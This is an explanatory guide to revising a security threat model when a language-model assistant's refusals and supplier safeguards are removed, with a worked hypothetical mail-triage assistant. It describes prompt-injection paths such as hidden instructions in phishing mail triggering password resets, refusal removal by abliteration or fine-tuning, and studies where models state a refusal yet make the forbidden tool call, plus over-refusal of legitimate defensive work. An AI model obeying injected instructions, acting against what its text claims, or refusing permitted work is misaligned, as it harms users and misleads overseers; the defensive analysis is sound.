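# Revising a threat model after a model's safeguards are removed

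## Threat models and the place of refusals in them

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system. It covers what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what defenses are in place. Security teams have written threat models for ordinary software for decades, and they now also write them for systems that contain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents. In these systems, the model itself is often one of the defenses, because suppliers train their models to decline harmful requests. A security analyst may rely on those refusals, whether or not the threat model states this.

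A model's refusals can disappear when the operator switches to another model, the supplier grants an exemption, or somebody retrains the model not to refuse. The system otherwise runs as before, but the threat model on file still describes a system with those refusals. Revising it means finding out which refusals are gone, which attacks they had been blocking, how serious those attacks are now, and what to do about them.

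### Assets, attackers and the routes between them

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces threat modeling to four questions about a team: what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did enough. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* gives the usual order of steps: draw the system's boundaries, list the assets, map how data moves, then list the threats.

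As an example, a hypothetical company's security team runs an assistant built on a language model. Employees report suspicious mail to the assistant, which reads it, runs attached code in an analysis sandbox (an isolated machine for observing what hostile code does) and opens a ticket for the human analysts. The assistant can also reset the password of an account that looks compromised. The model does these things through tool calls, which are structured instructions that make other software act.

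The assets here include the employees' accounts, the contents of their mail and the ticket queue. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds less tangible ones, such as users' trust in the system's output, and warns that teams often under-protect these. The most likely attacker is a stranger who sends phishing mail, which tricks its reader into giving something away, but an employee with a grudge could also attack.

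A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a party the operator trusts less to a part of the system it trusts more. The assistant's most exposed boundary is the inbox, because anyone can write text that the model will read. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this is hard to stop because a language model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

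An attack path is a sequence of steps, all of which must succeed, that leads from the attacker's starting point to a harm. For example, a stranger sends an email, an employee reports it, the model follows an instruction hidden in it, and the reset tool carries out the model's request. A control is anything that makes one of those steps fail, or fail more often. Since a path breaks if any single step fails, one good control is enough, and analysts tend to stop looking once they have found it. Their assessment of the path then depends heavily on whether that control really works.

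Every threat model also rests on assumptions. Some are written down ("only analysts can log in to the ticket system"), and others are so familiar that nobody thinks to record them. Microsoft places many of these unwritten assumptions in the software that assembles a model's prompts, where trust assumptions "quietly accumulate", and notes that users may assume safeguards that do not exist. NCC Group, a security consultancy that has attacked dozens of AI applications, reports that the most damaging weaknesses come mostly from mistaken assumptions about how the AI interacts with the conventional software around it, and seldom from the model itself.

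*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, defines threat modelling as an activity in a system's design and development. The Manifesto applies it throughout the system's life. Assumptions about a model need to be revisited throughout that life, because the model can change long after the design is finished.

### The layers behind "the model's safeguards"

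People usually use "safeguards" to mean several protections on a model, which are run by different parties and can be removed in different ways. "Guardrails", the more common term in the industry, is even vaguer. ETSI's definition covers any predefined constraint on an AI system's outputs and behaviour.

The innermost layer is trained refusal. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, describes how suppliers produce it. They show the model examples of declined requests, then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by other AI systems working from written principles. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so any copy of them includes the refusals. The Forum acknowledges that present methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability in place. A model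 that declines to write malicious code can generally still write it, and further training can quickly undo the refusals.

A supplier may wrap the model in a default system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation. It may also run classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. Some classifiers are language models with a short instruction to look for harmful content, while others monitor the model's internal activity as it computes an answer.

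The outermost layer is account monitoring, in which the supplier reviews a customer's use of the model over time and can suspend the account. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider this far easier than building safety into the model. The reviewer can examine hundreds of requests together, and sometimes a real attack that followed, whereas the model has to evaluate each request alone.

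| Layer | Who runs it | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The supplier trains it; afterwards it goes wherever the parameters go | A new model version, a special version with fewer refusals, further training by anyone who holds the parameters |
| Default system prompt | The supplier, or whoever hosts the model | An edit to the text, a change of host, a form of access that omits it |
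| Classifiers | The supplier, on its own servers | An exemption for a customer or a test, a move to the operator's servers |
| Account monitoring | The supplier's staff and software | A move to the operator's servers, where there is no supplier account |
| The surrounding system: permissions, network limits, approval steps, logs, user accounts | The operator | A change by the operator, or a flaw in the operator's own software |

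A model's safeguards can be changed independently of one another. OpenAI (2026) reports an internal test of its models' hacking ability in which the models had reduced refusals for cyber tasks and, as a separate change, ran without the production classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum describes suppliers who might give vetted safety researchers a model with less refusal training while checking the researchers' identity more strictly.

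The company's way of running its model determines who must supply the missing layers. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes companies that train a model, companies that operate one they obtained elsewhere, and companies that call one over the network from its supplier. A company that operates a model for customers has to put safety tools in place itself. A company that switches from calling a model to operating one therefore loses the supplier's classifiers and monitoring, even if the new model refuses as well as the old one did.

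The last row of the table differs from the others because neither a supplier's decision nor a change of model affects what the password-reset service will accept, as long as the operator has put the rule in the service rather than in the prompt.

### "The model would not do that"

Threat models rarely list refusals explicitly, even when their risk ratings depend on them. For example, someone in a review meeting asks what happens if an email tells the assistant to reset the finance director's password. Someone else answers that the model would not do that, and the group moves on. They record the attack path as low risk, and may give the reason as "mitigated by the model's safety training" or give no reason at all. Either way, they are now relying on an untested assumption as a control. Nobody is responsible for it, and the document doesn't record which model the speaker had in mind.

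Saying that a model "would not" do something treats it like a colleague whose character one knows. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a list of eight threats for teams that build on language models, has separate entries for anthropomorphization (crediting software with human intent or guilt) and over-reliance (accepting a model's results because that saves time and effort). Both fit the remark in the meeting. The habit is common among developers too. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), which draws on NCC Group's tests of dozens of applications, reports that many developers treat guardrails as a first-order security control.

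A permission check, by comparison, could be a few lines of code that make the reset service reject any request concerning a director's account. The check returns the same result for the same request every time, however politely or cleverly the message is phrased, and it changes only when the operator changes it.

Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker get past a permission check, but it can get past a model's refusal, because the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, as Microsoft points out. If a model carries out a given harmful request with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures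 will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Refusals also depend on wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests to language models from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate defensive purpose. The models refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when the student claimed authorisation. When the researchers removed that claim and left the tasks unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A claim that should have made refusal less likely, or at worst had no effect, therefore made the models more likely to refuse the same task. The requests were harmless and the models dated from 2024, so the figures don't measure how often a current model stops an attack.

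Refusals can change without any change to the operator's code. In that competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. In many applications, an operator can switch between such models by editing one line in a configuration file. If the model is hosted, the supplier can also update it or retune a classifier on its own servers without any action by the operator, and a reviewer who compares the operator's code before and after will find no difference.

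### How much credit a refusal deserves

Security people disagree about what to do with such a control. One camp would give it no credit.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is, with few exceptions, not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on facts the model does not have. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as any office email might. The harm comes from the attachment, which the person requesting the text need never show the model. A model could therefore refuse phishing requests reliably only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. They conclude that defences against misuse, such as mail scanners and blocklists of web addresses, belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Their argument concerns deliberate misuse by the user, and they think it holds less strongly for other failures,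 including prompt injection.

For prompt injection, the case comes from penetration testers. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by NCC Group, lists the model among the possible attackers. Operators "cannot rely on machine learning models to self-moderate", and should withhold from the model whatever they would withhold from an attacker. This need not mean removing the model. In nccdavid's example, a model decides when to shut down a dangerous factory line, and the architects keep it but add fixed checks that stop the line under known hazardous conditions, whatever the model concludes. Brauchler turned the idea into a test in which the analyst replaces every model in the design, or at least every model that receives untrusted data, with a threat actor and sees what damage follows. The test gives no credit for refusals because it treats the model as an attacker.

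Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, give similar advice from NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads strangers' mail should therefore have no privileged tools. The invented company's assistant reads strangers' mail and can reset passwords, so it breaks the rule even before any safeguards are removed.

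The other camp would count refusals in part, as far as someone has measured them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who stack several safeguards and test them separately and together. Some have begun to use the results to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after the mitigations. The Forum also says that a model with stronger trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions. Its members build these models, which is a reason for some caution, and it concedes that the field lacks reliable ways to assess how well such training works. Still, a refusal that fails one time in fifty is useful if someone is monitoring for attacks. David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an attack, and failed tool calls in the log can expose them early.

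This camp has the stronger case for some content, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is later used. No additional context would change the model's answer, and no later scanner or permission check can undo the harm, so refusal by the model is the right control. Narayanan and Kapoor first put non-consensual intimate imagery in the same class, but withdrew it because a model cannot know who consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to refuse all nude images. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* makes a similar case for refusing detailed directions for hurting people.

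The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Brauchler himself counts guardrails as defence in depth, the practice of adding further layers behind the main ones, and objects to using them as the first line of defence. The remaining dispute depends on where the harm happens. If it happens through a tool call, the operator can put a check on the tool, and there is little reason to lower the risk estimate because the model refuses. If the text itself is the harm, there is no tool to check, and the operator has to rely on refusals or classifiers. Some cases fall between these two, such as working malware that the assistant writes and someone uses elsewhere. The operator then controls neither where the malware is used nor what the user intends, and a measured refusal rate may be the best figure available. But that rate describes one model on one date, so a lower risk estimate based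 on it no longer holds once the model changes.

### The assistant changes models

The invented company's assistant first used a hosted model, which the team called over the network from its supplier, and the model refused some of the malware work. This is realistic. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 34.3% of the malware-analysis requests in the student competition. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others, had a similar problem in July 2026, described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It tried to analyse the log of an intrusion with commercial hosted models, but the suppliers' guardrails blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face does not specify whether refusals or classifiers did the blocking. Its staff instead analysed the log, which had more than 17,000 recorded events, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight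 model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Running it on their own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Nothing in that account suggests that Hugging Face removed GLM-5.2's refusals. The invented team goes further and installs an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already removed. The model no longer refuses the malware work. The team has also lost the supplier's default system prompt, classifiers and account monitoring, which all ran on the supplier's side, though it thinks of the change as the loss of one safeguard. It has not changed the inbox, the sandbox, the ticket queue, the password-reset tool or the threat model, which it wrote for the hosted model.

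## Establishing which safeguards are gone and measuring the difference

The hypothetical team could have identified its lost safeguards in a few minutes by asking, for each layer, who ran it before, who runs it now, and whether anyone has checked it since. These questions don't show how much the surviving layers have weakened or how much protection the missing ones gave. To measure that, the team has to test both the old and new configurations and compare the results.

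### Events that should trigger a review

The team at least knows something changed, because it installed the new model. Refusals can also weaken unintentionally, and then the operator needs some other sign of the change.

| Event | What the operator may lose | How the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate move to a less restricted model or setting | Trained refusals or classifiers; on the operator's own machines, also the default system prompt and account monitoring | Somebody approved the change, though perhaps without listing every layer it affects |
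| Fine-tuning for an ordinary task | Some of the trained refusals | Nothing visible changes; only a repeated refusal test reveals it |
| A supplier's new version of a hosted model | Some trained refusals, a classifier setting or the default system prompt | Release notes, if the supplier publishes them; otherwise a scheduled replay of fixed test requests |
| A model that differs from its label | Any layer, depending on what the operator really received | A comparison with the publisher's original files, and the refusal test |

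Deliberate changes are the easiest to spot, but they can happen without formal approval, because an engineer can download a model without refusals as easily as any other. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Hugging Face hosted 3,471 original models of this kind by early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. These figures are rough because they count repositories, which a language model classified without any human check. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that use such models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. Cybersecurity tools, some of them offensive, made up 16% of the applications, so the invented team's choice is not unusual. A supplier's exemption, for example through a trusted-access programme for vetted customers, also counts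 as a deliberate change, even if it removes only a classifier.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, is harder to catch because the engineer is watching the model's accuracy on that task rather than its safety. Suppliers that sell fine-tuning do not repeat their expensive safety training afterwards. They implicitly assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025, *SafeTuneBed*), but often it doesn't. When Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on ordinary agent tasks, the models refused less and carried out more harmful tasks. In the two models that *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports on, even training on school maths problems weakened safety substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did.

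The effect varies, though. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared seven public derivatives of a small Llama model with the original and found that they ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better on a 100-point safety score. Combining several fine-tuned add-ons may also invalidate the safety assumptions under which developers evaluated each one, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

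A version change can also make a model's behaviour better or worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested the old and new versions of nine model families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT rose by 14.9 points. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude versions gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that, over several generations, refusal behaviour was more stable within a model family than between families. That evidence comes from a test of hateful text and may have little bearing on agents. It is still reasonable to expect an update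 to shift behaviour less than a change of supplier would.

An operator may not hear about an update. While researchers were designing the persuasion test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the Gemini models they were using changed twice, and refusal rates differed between versions. The last version was much safer than the earlier ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that companies hosting models also choose default system prompts and sampling settings, usually without documenting them. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions an operator could ask a supplier before signing. Does the safety report name the exact version it evaluated? Does the supplier repeat the evaluation after an update, and does it publish differences in refusal rates? If the answers are no, the operator can replay a fixed set of requests on a schedule, which *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) proposes as a way to check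 a hosted model's identity. A sustained change in the responses is evidence that the model has changed, though it cannot prove which model is now running.

A model's label can overstate or understate its safeguards. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers of access to well-known models served a different model from the one they advertised. An operator who buys from such a reseller may never have had the refusals that the threat model assumes. Conversely, a model advertised as lacking refusals may still have many of them. One of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested was labelled this way but scored only 2 points below the original on safety. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that 20 modified models still turned down about a quarter of unsafe requests on average. They complied with 74.1%, compared with 18.8% for 5 unmodified models.

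### Running the same requests through both configurations

The invented team sends the same requests to both configurations and records what each model writes and tries to do. It takes the harmful requests from its own threat model, such as resetting the password of a healthy account, copying an employee's private mail into a ticket that others can read, or writing working malware. Public test sets are a useful supplement, but most contain chat requests that have little to do with a mail assistant. The harmless requests come from the assistant's normal work, including the malware analysis that the hosted model used to refuse.

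Every request goes to each configuration once in plain chat and once with the tools attached. The tools should be stand-ins that record the call and return a plausible answer, so that the test doesn't change anyone's real password. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used such stand-ins to test six leading models, and scored each call when the model attempted it, before any other software could block it. This separates the model's own behaviour from the protection the surrounding system provides.

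A short program can score the actions by checking which tool the model called and with what arguments. For example, a reset request for an account marked as healthy in the test case always counts as a violation. Scoring the text takes more judgement, so researchers usually have another language model do it and check a sample of its verdicts. The harmless requests also show how often the scoring rules raise false alarms. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of harmless interactions overall, but 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which called tools more freely than the tasks required.

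The test setup should match the live system in everything except the model and the layers that went with it. The system prompt matters most. In the same study, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of adversarial tests under a neutral prompt, 73% when the prompt added safety instructions, and 16% when it encouraged tool use. A tester who writes a new prompt is therefore measuring a different system from the live one.

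It also helps to count how often the model uses tools at all. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked much safer than the other models because it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of tests, but it called no tools in 74% of all tests. In the tests where a model did call a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A model that looks safe because it rarely acts could therefore make more forbidden calls after a prompt change that makes it more active.

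The test for the invented assistant should put many of the harmful requests inside reported emails, where a stranger would put them. The team should also run the test before it gives up the old configuration. Once a supplier retires a model, the team can no longer test it for comparison, so it is worth testing every configuration when it goes live and keeping the results.

The invented team still has access to its hosted model and gets these results, with 300 requests in each row:

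| Requests and outcome | Hosted model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in chat: the model complied | 15 (5%) | 285 (95%) |
| Harmful, with tools: the model attempted the forbidden action | 60 (20%) | 270 (90%) |
| Harmless: the model refused | 60 (20%) | 3 (1%) |

With tools attached, the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, has risen from 20% to 90%. The new model also refuses almost no legitimate work, which is what the team wanted.

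### How far to trust the counts

These percentages are estimates from samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The interval is about 16% to 25% for 60 out of 300, and about 86% to 93% for 270 out of 300. These ranges are far enough apart that the team can conclude without further statistics that the replacement complies more.

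Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose the team had kept its hosted model, and forbidden actions had risen from 60 to 75 out of 300 after the supplier updated it. If the team treats the two results as separate samples, the rise of 5 percentage points has an interval from −1.7 to 11.7, which includes zero, so the update might have made no difference.

Both versions received the same 300 requests, so the team can compare them request by request. Suppose both versions attempted the forbidden action on 57 requests, only the old version did on 3, and only the new version did on 18. Only the 21 requests on which the versions differed help show which is worse. With *b* for the 18, *c* for the 3 and *n* for the 300, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. That gives a difference of 5 percentage points with a standard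 error of 1.5 and a 95% interval from about 2 to 8, so the update did make the model worse. Pairing the requests removes most of the noise that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others, and it requires no extra testing.

If a model commits no violations in *n* independent tests, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This bound, called the rule of three, is the rate *p* at which a model would pass all *n* tests only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. A model with no violations in 300 tests could therefore have a true rate of about 1%, and at that rate a persistent attacker will probably get through. To support a claim of at most one violation in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 tests with no violations.

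All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Sending a model 100 requests three times each does not give 300 independent tests, because a request that fails once is likely to fail again. Cartagena and Teixeira, who ran each case three times, acknowledge that this made their results look more certain than they were. When they repeated the analysis with one run per case, 13 of their 16 significant differences remained significant. The requests also have to resemble the ones the system will face, and no formula can correct for a mismatch. Attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random.

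### What remains after someone removes a model's refusals

Labeling a model as having no refusals gives little idea of how it will perform on a test. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) made two altered versions of each of six small open-weight models (4 to 14 billion parameters), using a different method to remove refusals in each version. He gave the originals and the altered versions 323 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard refusal test, and 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows four of the models under one of the two methods.

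| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Helped with cyberattacks, before | Helped with cyberattacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 9.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 38.7% | 67.7% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning version | 39.3% | 26.5% | 59.0% | 82.4% |

The same alteration nearly eliminated refusals in one model and barely affected them in another. The columns on cyberattacks matter more for a threat model. The unaltered Llama-3.1-8B refused almost everything in StrongREJECT but helped with almost every cyberattack request. An analyst who read only its StrongREJECT score might wrongly mark an attack path as blocked. Removing this model's refusals would add almost nothing to the risk of cyberattacks, whereas removing Qwen3-4B's would add a great deal.

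A model that refuses less can also become less useful to an attacker. Under the other alteration, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B refused far less (34.8%) but helped with only 60.1% of cyberattacks, down from 80.5%. That alteration also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks by 13.4% on average. Halloran also took models altered by the first method and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, and some of their refusals came back. Fine-tuning is therefore a reason to test a model again, even if it already refused little.

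This is a single study of small models, some of them more than two years old, and it measured only text, so its figures can't be used for anyone else's threat model. It does show why the invented team needs results for its own model and kinds of request.

### Refusals that never covered the tools

In the invented results, the hosted model complied with 5% of harmful requests in chat but attempted 20% of the forbidden actions when it had tools. Several research groups found gaps of this kind in 2026.

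For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in groups of three that made the same request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus added pressure on the model. Twenty fixed rules defined the forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health data or making a change without the required approval. The five open-weight models tested refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% still led to an unsafe tool call when made with tools and no added pressure.

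A high refusal rate in chat did not predict safe tool use. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe tool calls on 52% of the ones it had refused. Llama-3.1-70B refused about as often but made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped every model, but Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 3% for Gemma-3-27B.

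In this design, the prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the change of wording may explain part of the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the request word for word the same and changing only the instructions around it. In all eight open-weight models tested, refusals fell when the model could see a relevant tool, even if the instructions asked it to reply in conversation. They fell further when the instructions told it to act. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 78.0%. The models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools available, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it.

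Larger models have this problem too. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models and found that each sometimes refused in its text but made the forbidden call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls alongside 79% of its written refusals. Someone who read only the text of those conversations would have counted them as safe.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, found a much smaller effect. They gave 11 models that can read images a set of harmless tools, such as ones for zooming in or extracting text, and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests in their final answers. Every model refused less often with the tools, with drops ranging from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls in a session grew.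 The most likely reason for the smaller effect is that the harm was in the text of the answer, and suppliers mostly train models to refuse harmful text. The invented assistant is closer to the other studies because its worst outcomes happen through a tool.

None of these experiments reproduces the assistant's situation exactly. Gupta and colleagues tested single tool calls that were never executed, and they say their setup cannot include instructions hidden in a document that a tool returns. The size of the gap also varies so much between models and designs that a figure from one of these papers should not be reused for another system. But all the experiments find a gap in the same direction, and the old threat model may well have overstated the protection that refusals gave. If the invented team's analysts were thinking of the hosted model's chat behaviour when they said it "would not do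 that", they underestimated its compliance rate by a factor of four. The revised threat model should correct that old figure as well as add the new one. Otherwise it will attribute the whole risk to the change of model, when part of it already existed.

### Changes in work that no model refuses

If removing a model's refusals changed nothing else, the team could keep every part of the threat model that doesn't involve a refusal. Fafuła (2026) tested this assumption in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a common name for one way of removing refusals). He compared two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with abliterated versions made by the same third party. All four models read identical briefings on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall the following week. Each model made five predictions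 per stock per week, for a total of 21,600.

The task gives a model no reason to refuse, and the originals never did. Yet the altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7), and their predictions were no better. In both families, the altered versions also used fewer words that express uncertainty. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen, so nobody could have predicted the change in one model from the change in the other.

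Fafuła also found that the altered Gemma model came with an outdated prompt template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the form a model expects. The template wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into literal characters. He noticed because he was comparing the exact text that each model received, and he discarded the results and reran that part with the right template. An operator who skipped this check could deploy a model that receives garbled safety instructions. An earlier pilot had a similar problem because its two models had been compressed with different tools, and its main finding did not hold up in a clean comparison.

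This evidence comes from one author's draft, which tested one task in Polish, on models altered by one party, over a period when the market was mostly rising. It doesn't show that an altered model would be too optimistic about suspicious mail. But an assistant that screens email for danger constantly makes judgements under uncertainty, and a shift of 7 to 12 points in them would matter more than many refusals do. The replacement therefore has to be assessed as a different model, including on work its predecessor never refused.

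For the invented team, this means adding old employee reports with known answers to the test and comparing how often each model calls a dangerous email safe. The team also switched model families, so its comparison can't separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the new family. Adding the unaltered version of the same open-weight model as a third configuration would separate them. It would also show whether the team needed a model without refusals at all, since Hugging Face apparently didn't need one.

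## Finding the attack paths that depended on refusal

The tests gave the invented team a new compliance rate. To find out which attacks it makes more likely, the team goes back to the threat model on file and works out what used to stop each attack path. The file lists four:

- A: a hidden instruction in a phishing mail makes the assistant reset an employee's password and mail the new one to the attacker.
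- B: an analyst asks for working exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and the code later leaves the sandbox.
- C: an attacker logs in to the ticket system with a stolen password.
- D: a hidden instruction asks the assistant to look up who handles invoices and send that person's name and phone number to an outside address.

Paths A and D depend on the assistant's ability to search the staff directory and send mail. The original system description left out both abilities because they seemed too ordinary to mention.

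### Drawing the paths as attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced a notation that shows where an attack path could be stopped, which a sentence describing the path hides. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of reaching it underneath. Some entries are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while others are steps that must all succeed. In Schneier's example of a safe, a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Learning it by eavesdropping requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it aloud.

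Here is part of a tree for the invented company:

- Goal: an outsider controls an employee's account. Any one of these is enough:
  - The employee types the password into a fake login page.
  - The assistant resets the password for the outsider (path A). All of these must happen:
    - The phishing mail gets past the mail filter.
    - An employee reports it to the assistant.
    - The model carries out the hidden instruction.
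    - The reset tool accepts the request.
    - The new password reaches the outsider.

The analyst marks each of the lowest entries as possible or impossible and works upwards. A goal with alternatives is possible if any of them is, and a goal that requires several steps is possible only if all of them are. If the team had marked "the model carries out the hidden instruction" as impossible, the whole branch for path A was closed, and changing that mark opens it. Schneier recommends using trees to recalculate after a system changes and to list the assumptions on which its security rests. The tree also shows that some attacks, such as the fake login page, worked before the new model arrived and still do.

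*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts the notation to AI agents. It starts with damage to a particular asset, such as the theft of customer records, and splits it into objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Under each objective it lists alternative techniques, and under each technique the routes that the system offers. In the paper's worked example, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The attacker's two objectives are to redirect the model and to get the records out of the system. Drawing them separately reminds the analyst that even if the model obeys the attacker, the records can't be stolen unless they also have a way out.

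### Writing down what stops each step

Next, the team writes beside each step what would make it fail. On path A, the mail filter catches some phishing, and the company encourages employees to report it. The reset tool accepts any request from the assistant, and the assistant can mail anyone, so only the model's refusal would stop those steps.

"The model" is too vague an entry because it could mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that it ignores instructions found in mail, or that it obeys a line in the system prompt. Each of these needs its own entry with the date of its last test. Refusals in chat and refusals to use a tool also need separate entries. Rodríguez and colleagues altered the input or the model's internal activity and found that refusals failed more easily in the tool setting.

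The list of controls will leave out much of the reliance on the model, so the team has to search its other documents. Useful search terms include "would not", "should only", "appropriate", "aligned", "guardrails" and "the assistant decides". A low rating with an empty reason column may also depend on the model. The system prompt needs checking too, because each "never do this" in it is a control that works only if the model obeys. Old test plans may show that somebody dropped a test after the hosted model refused the request. The team can also ask people who attended the original review, since remarks such as "the model would not do that" were often left out of the minutes.

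Diagrams can also reveal where a design relied on refusal. nccdavid warns that if a model reads material from strangers and the diagram never shows the model as a possible threat actor, the design probably has a weakness there.

In the invented company's file, path A is rated low with no reason given. Path B has the note "model declines to write weaponised code". Path D is listed as "mitigated by the model's safety training", which turns out to be wrong.

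### Refusing a harmful request and ignoring an injected one

Paths A and D both begin with an instruction hidden in an email, but refusal could have helped only with A. Refusal depends on whether the model judges the requested act to be harmful, while resistance to prompt injection depends on whether it recognizes that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. Emailing out an employee's new password, as in A, might well prompt a refusal. Giving a supplier the phone number of the person who handles invoices, as in D, is routine office work, so only resistance to injection would stop it.

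In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) score resistance separately from restraint, by which they mean staying within the authority the user granted. When an agent deletes a record, the harm depends on whether the user authorized the deletion and whose instruction the agent was following. Neither fact appears in the model's output, so they score the two separately.

Measurements support treating refusal and resistance as different abilities. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 computer tasks and hid 56 kinds of attack in the files, settings and program output that the models would read during them. Over 26,220 runs without added defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut its runs short. The others ranged from 8.4% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more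 than 1.0% of its runs, so nearly all the failed attacks failed for some other reason, perhaps because the model ignored the instruction, never reached it, or couldn't carry it out. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as part of the job. It followed them in 26.3% of runs and completed the user's own task in 94.3%.

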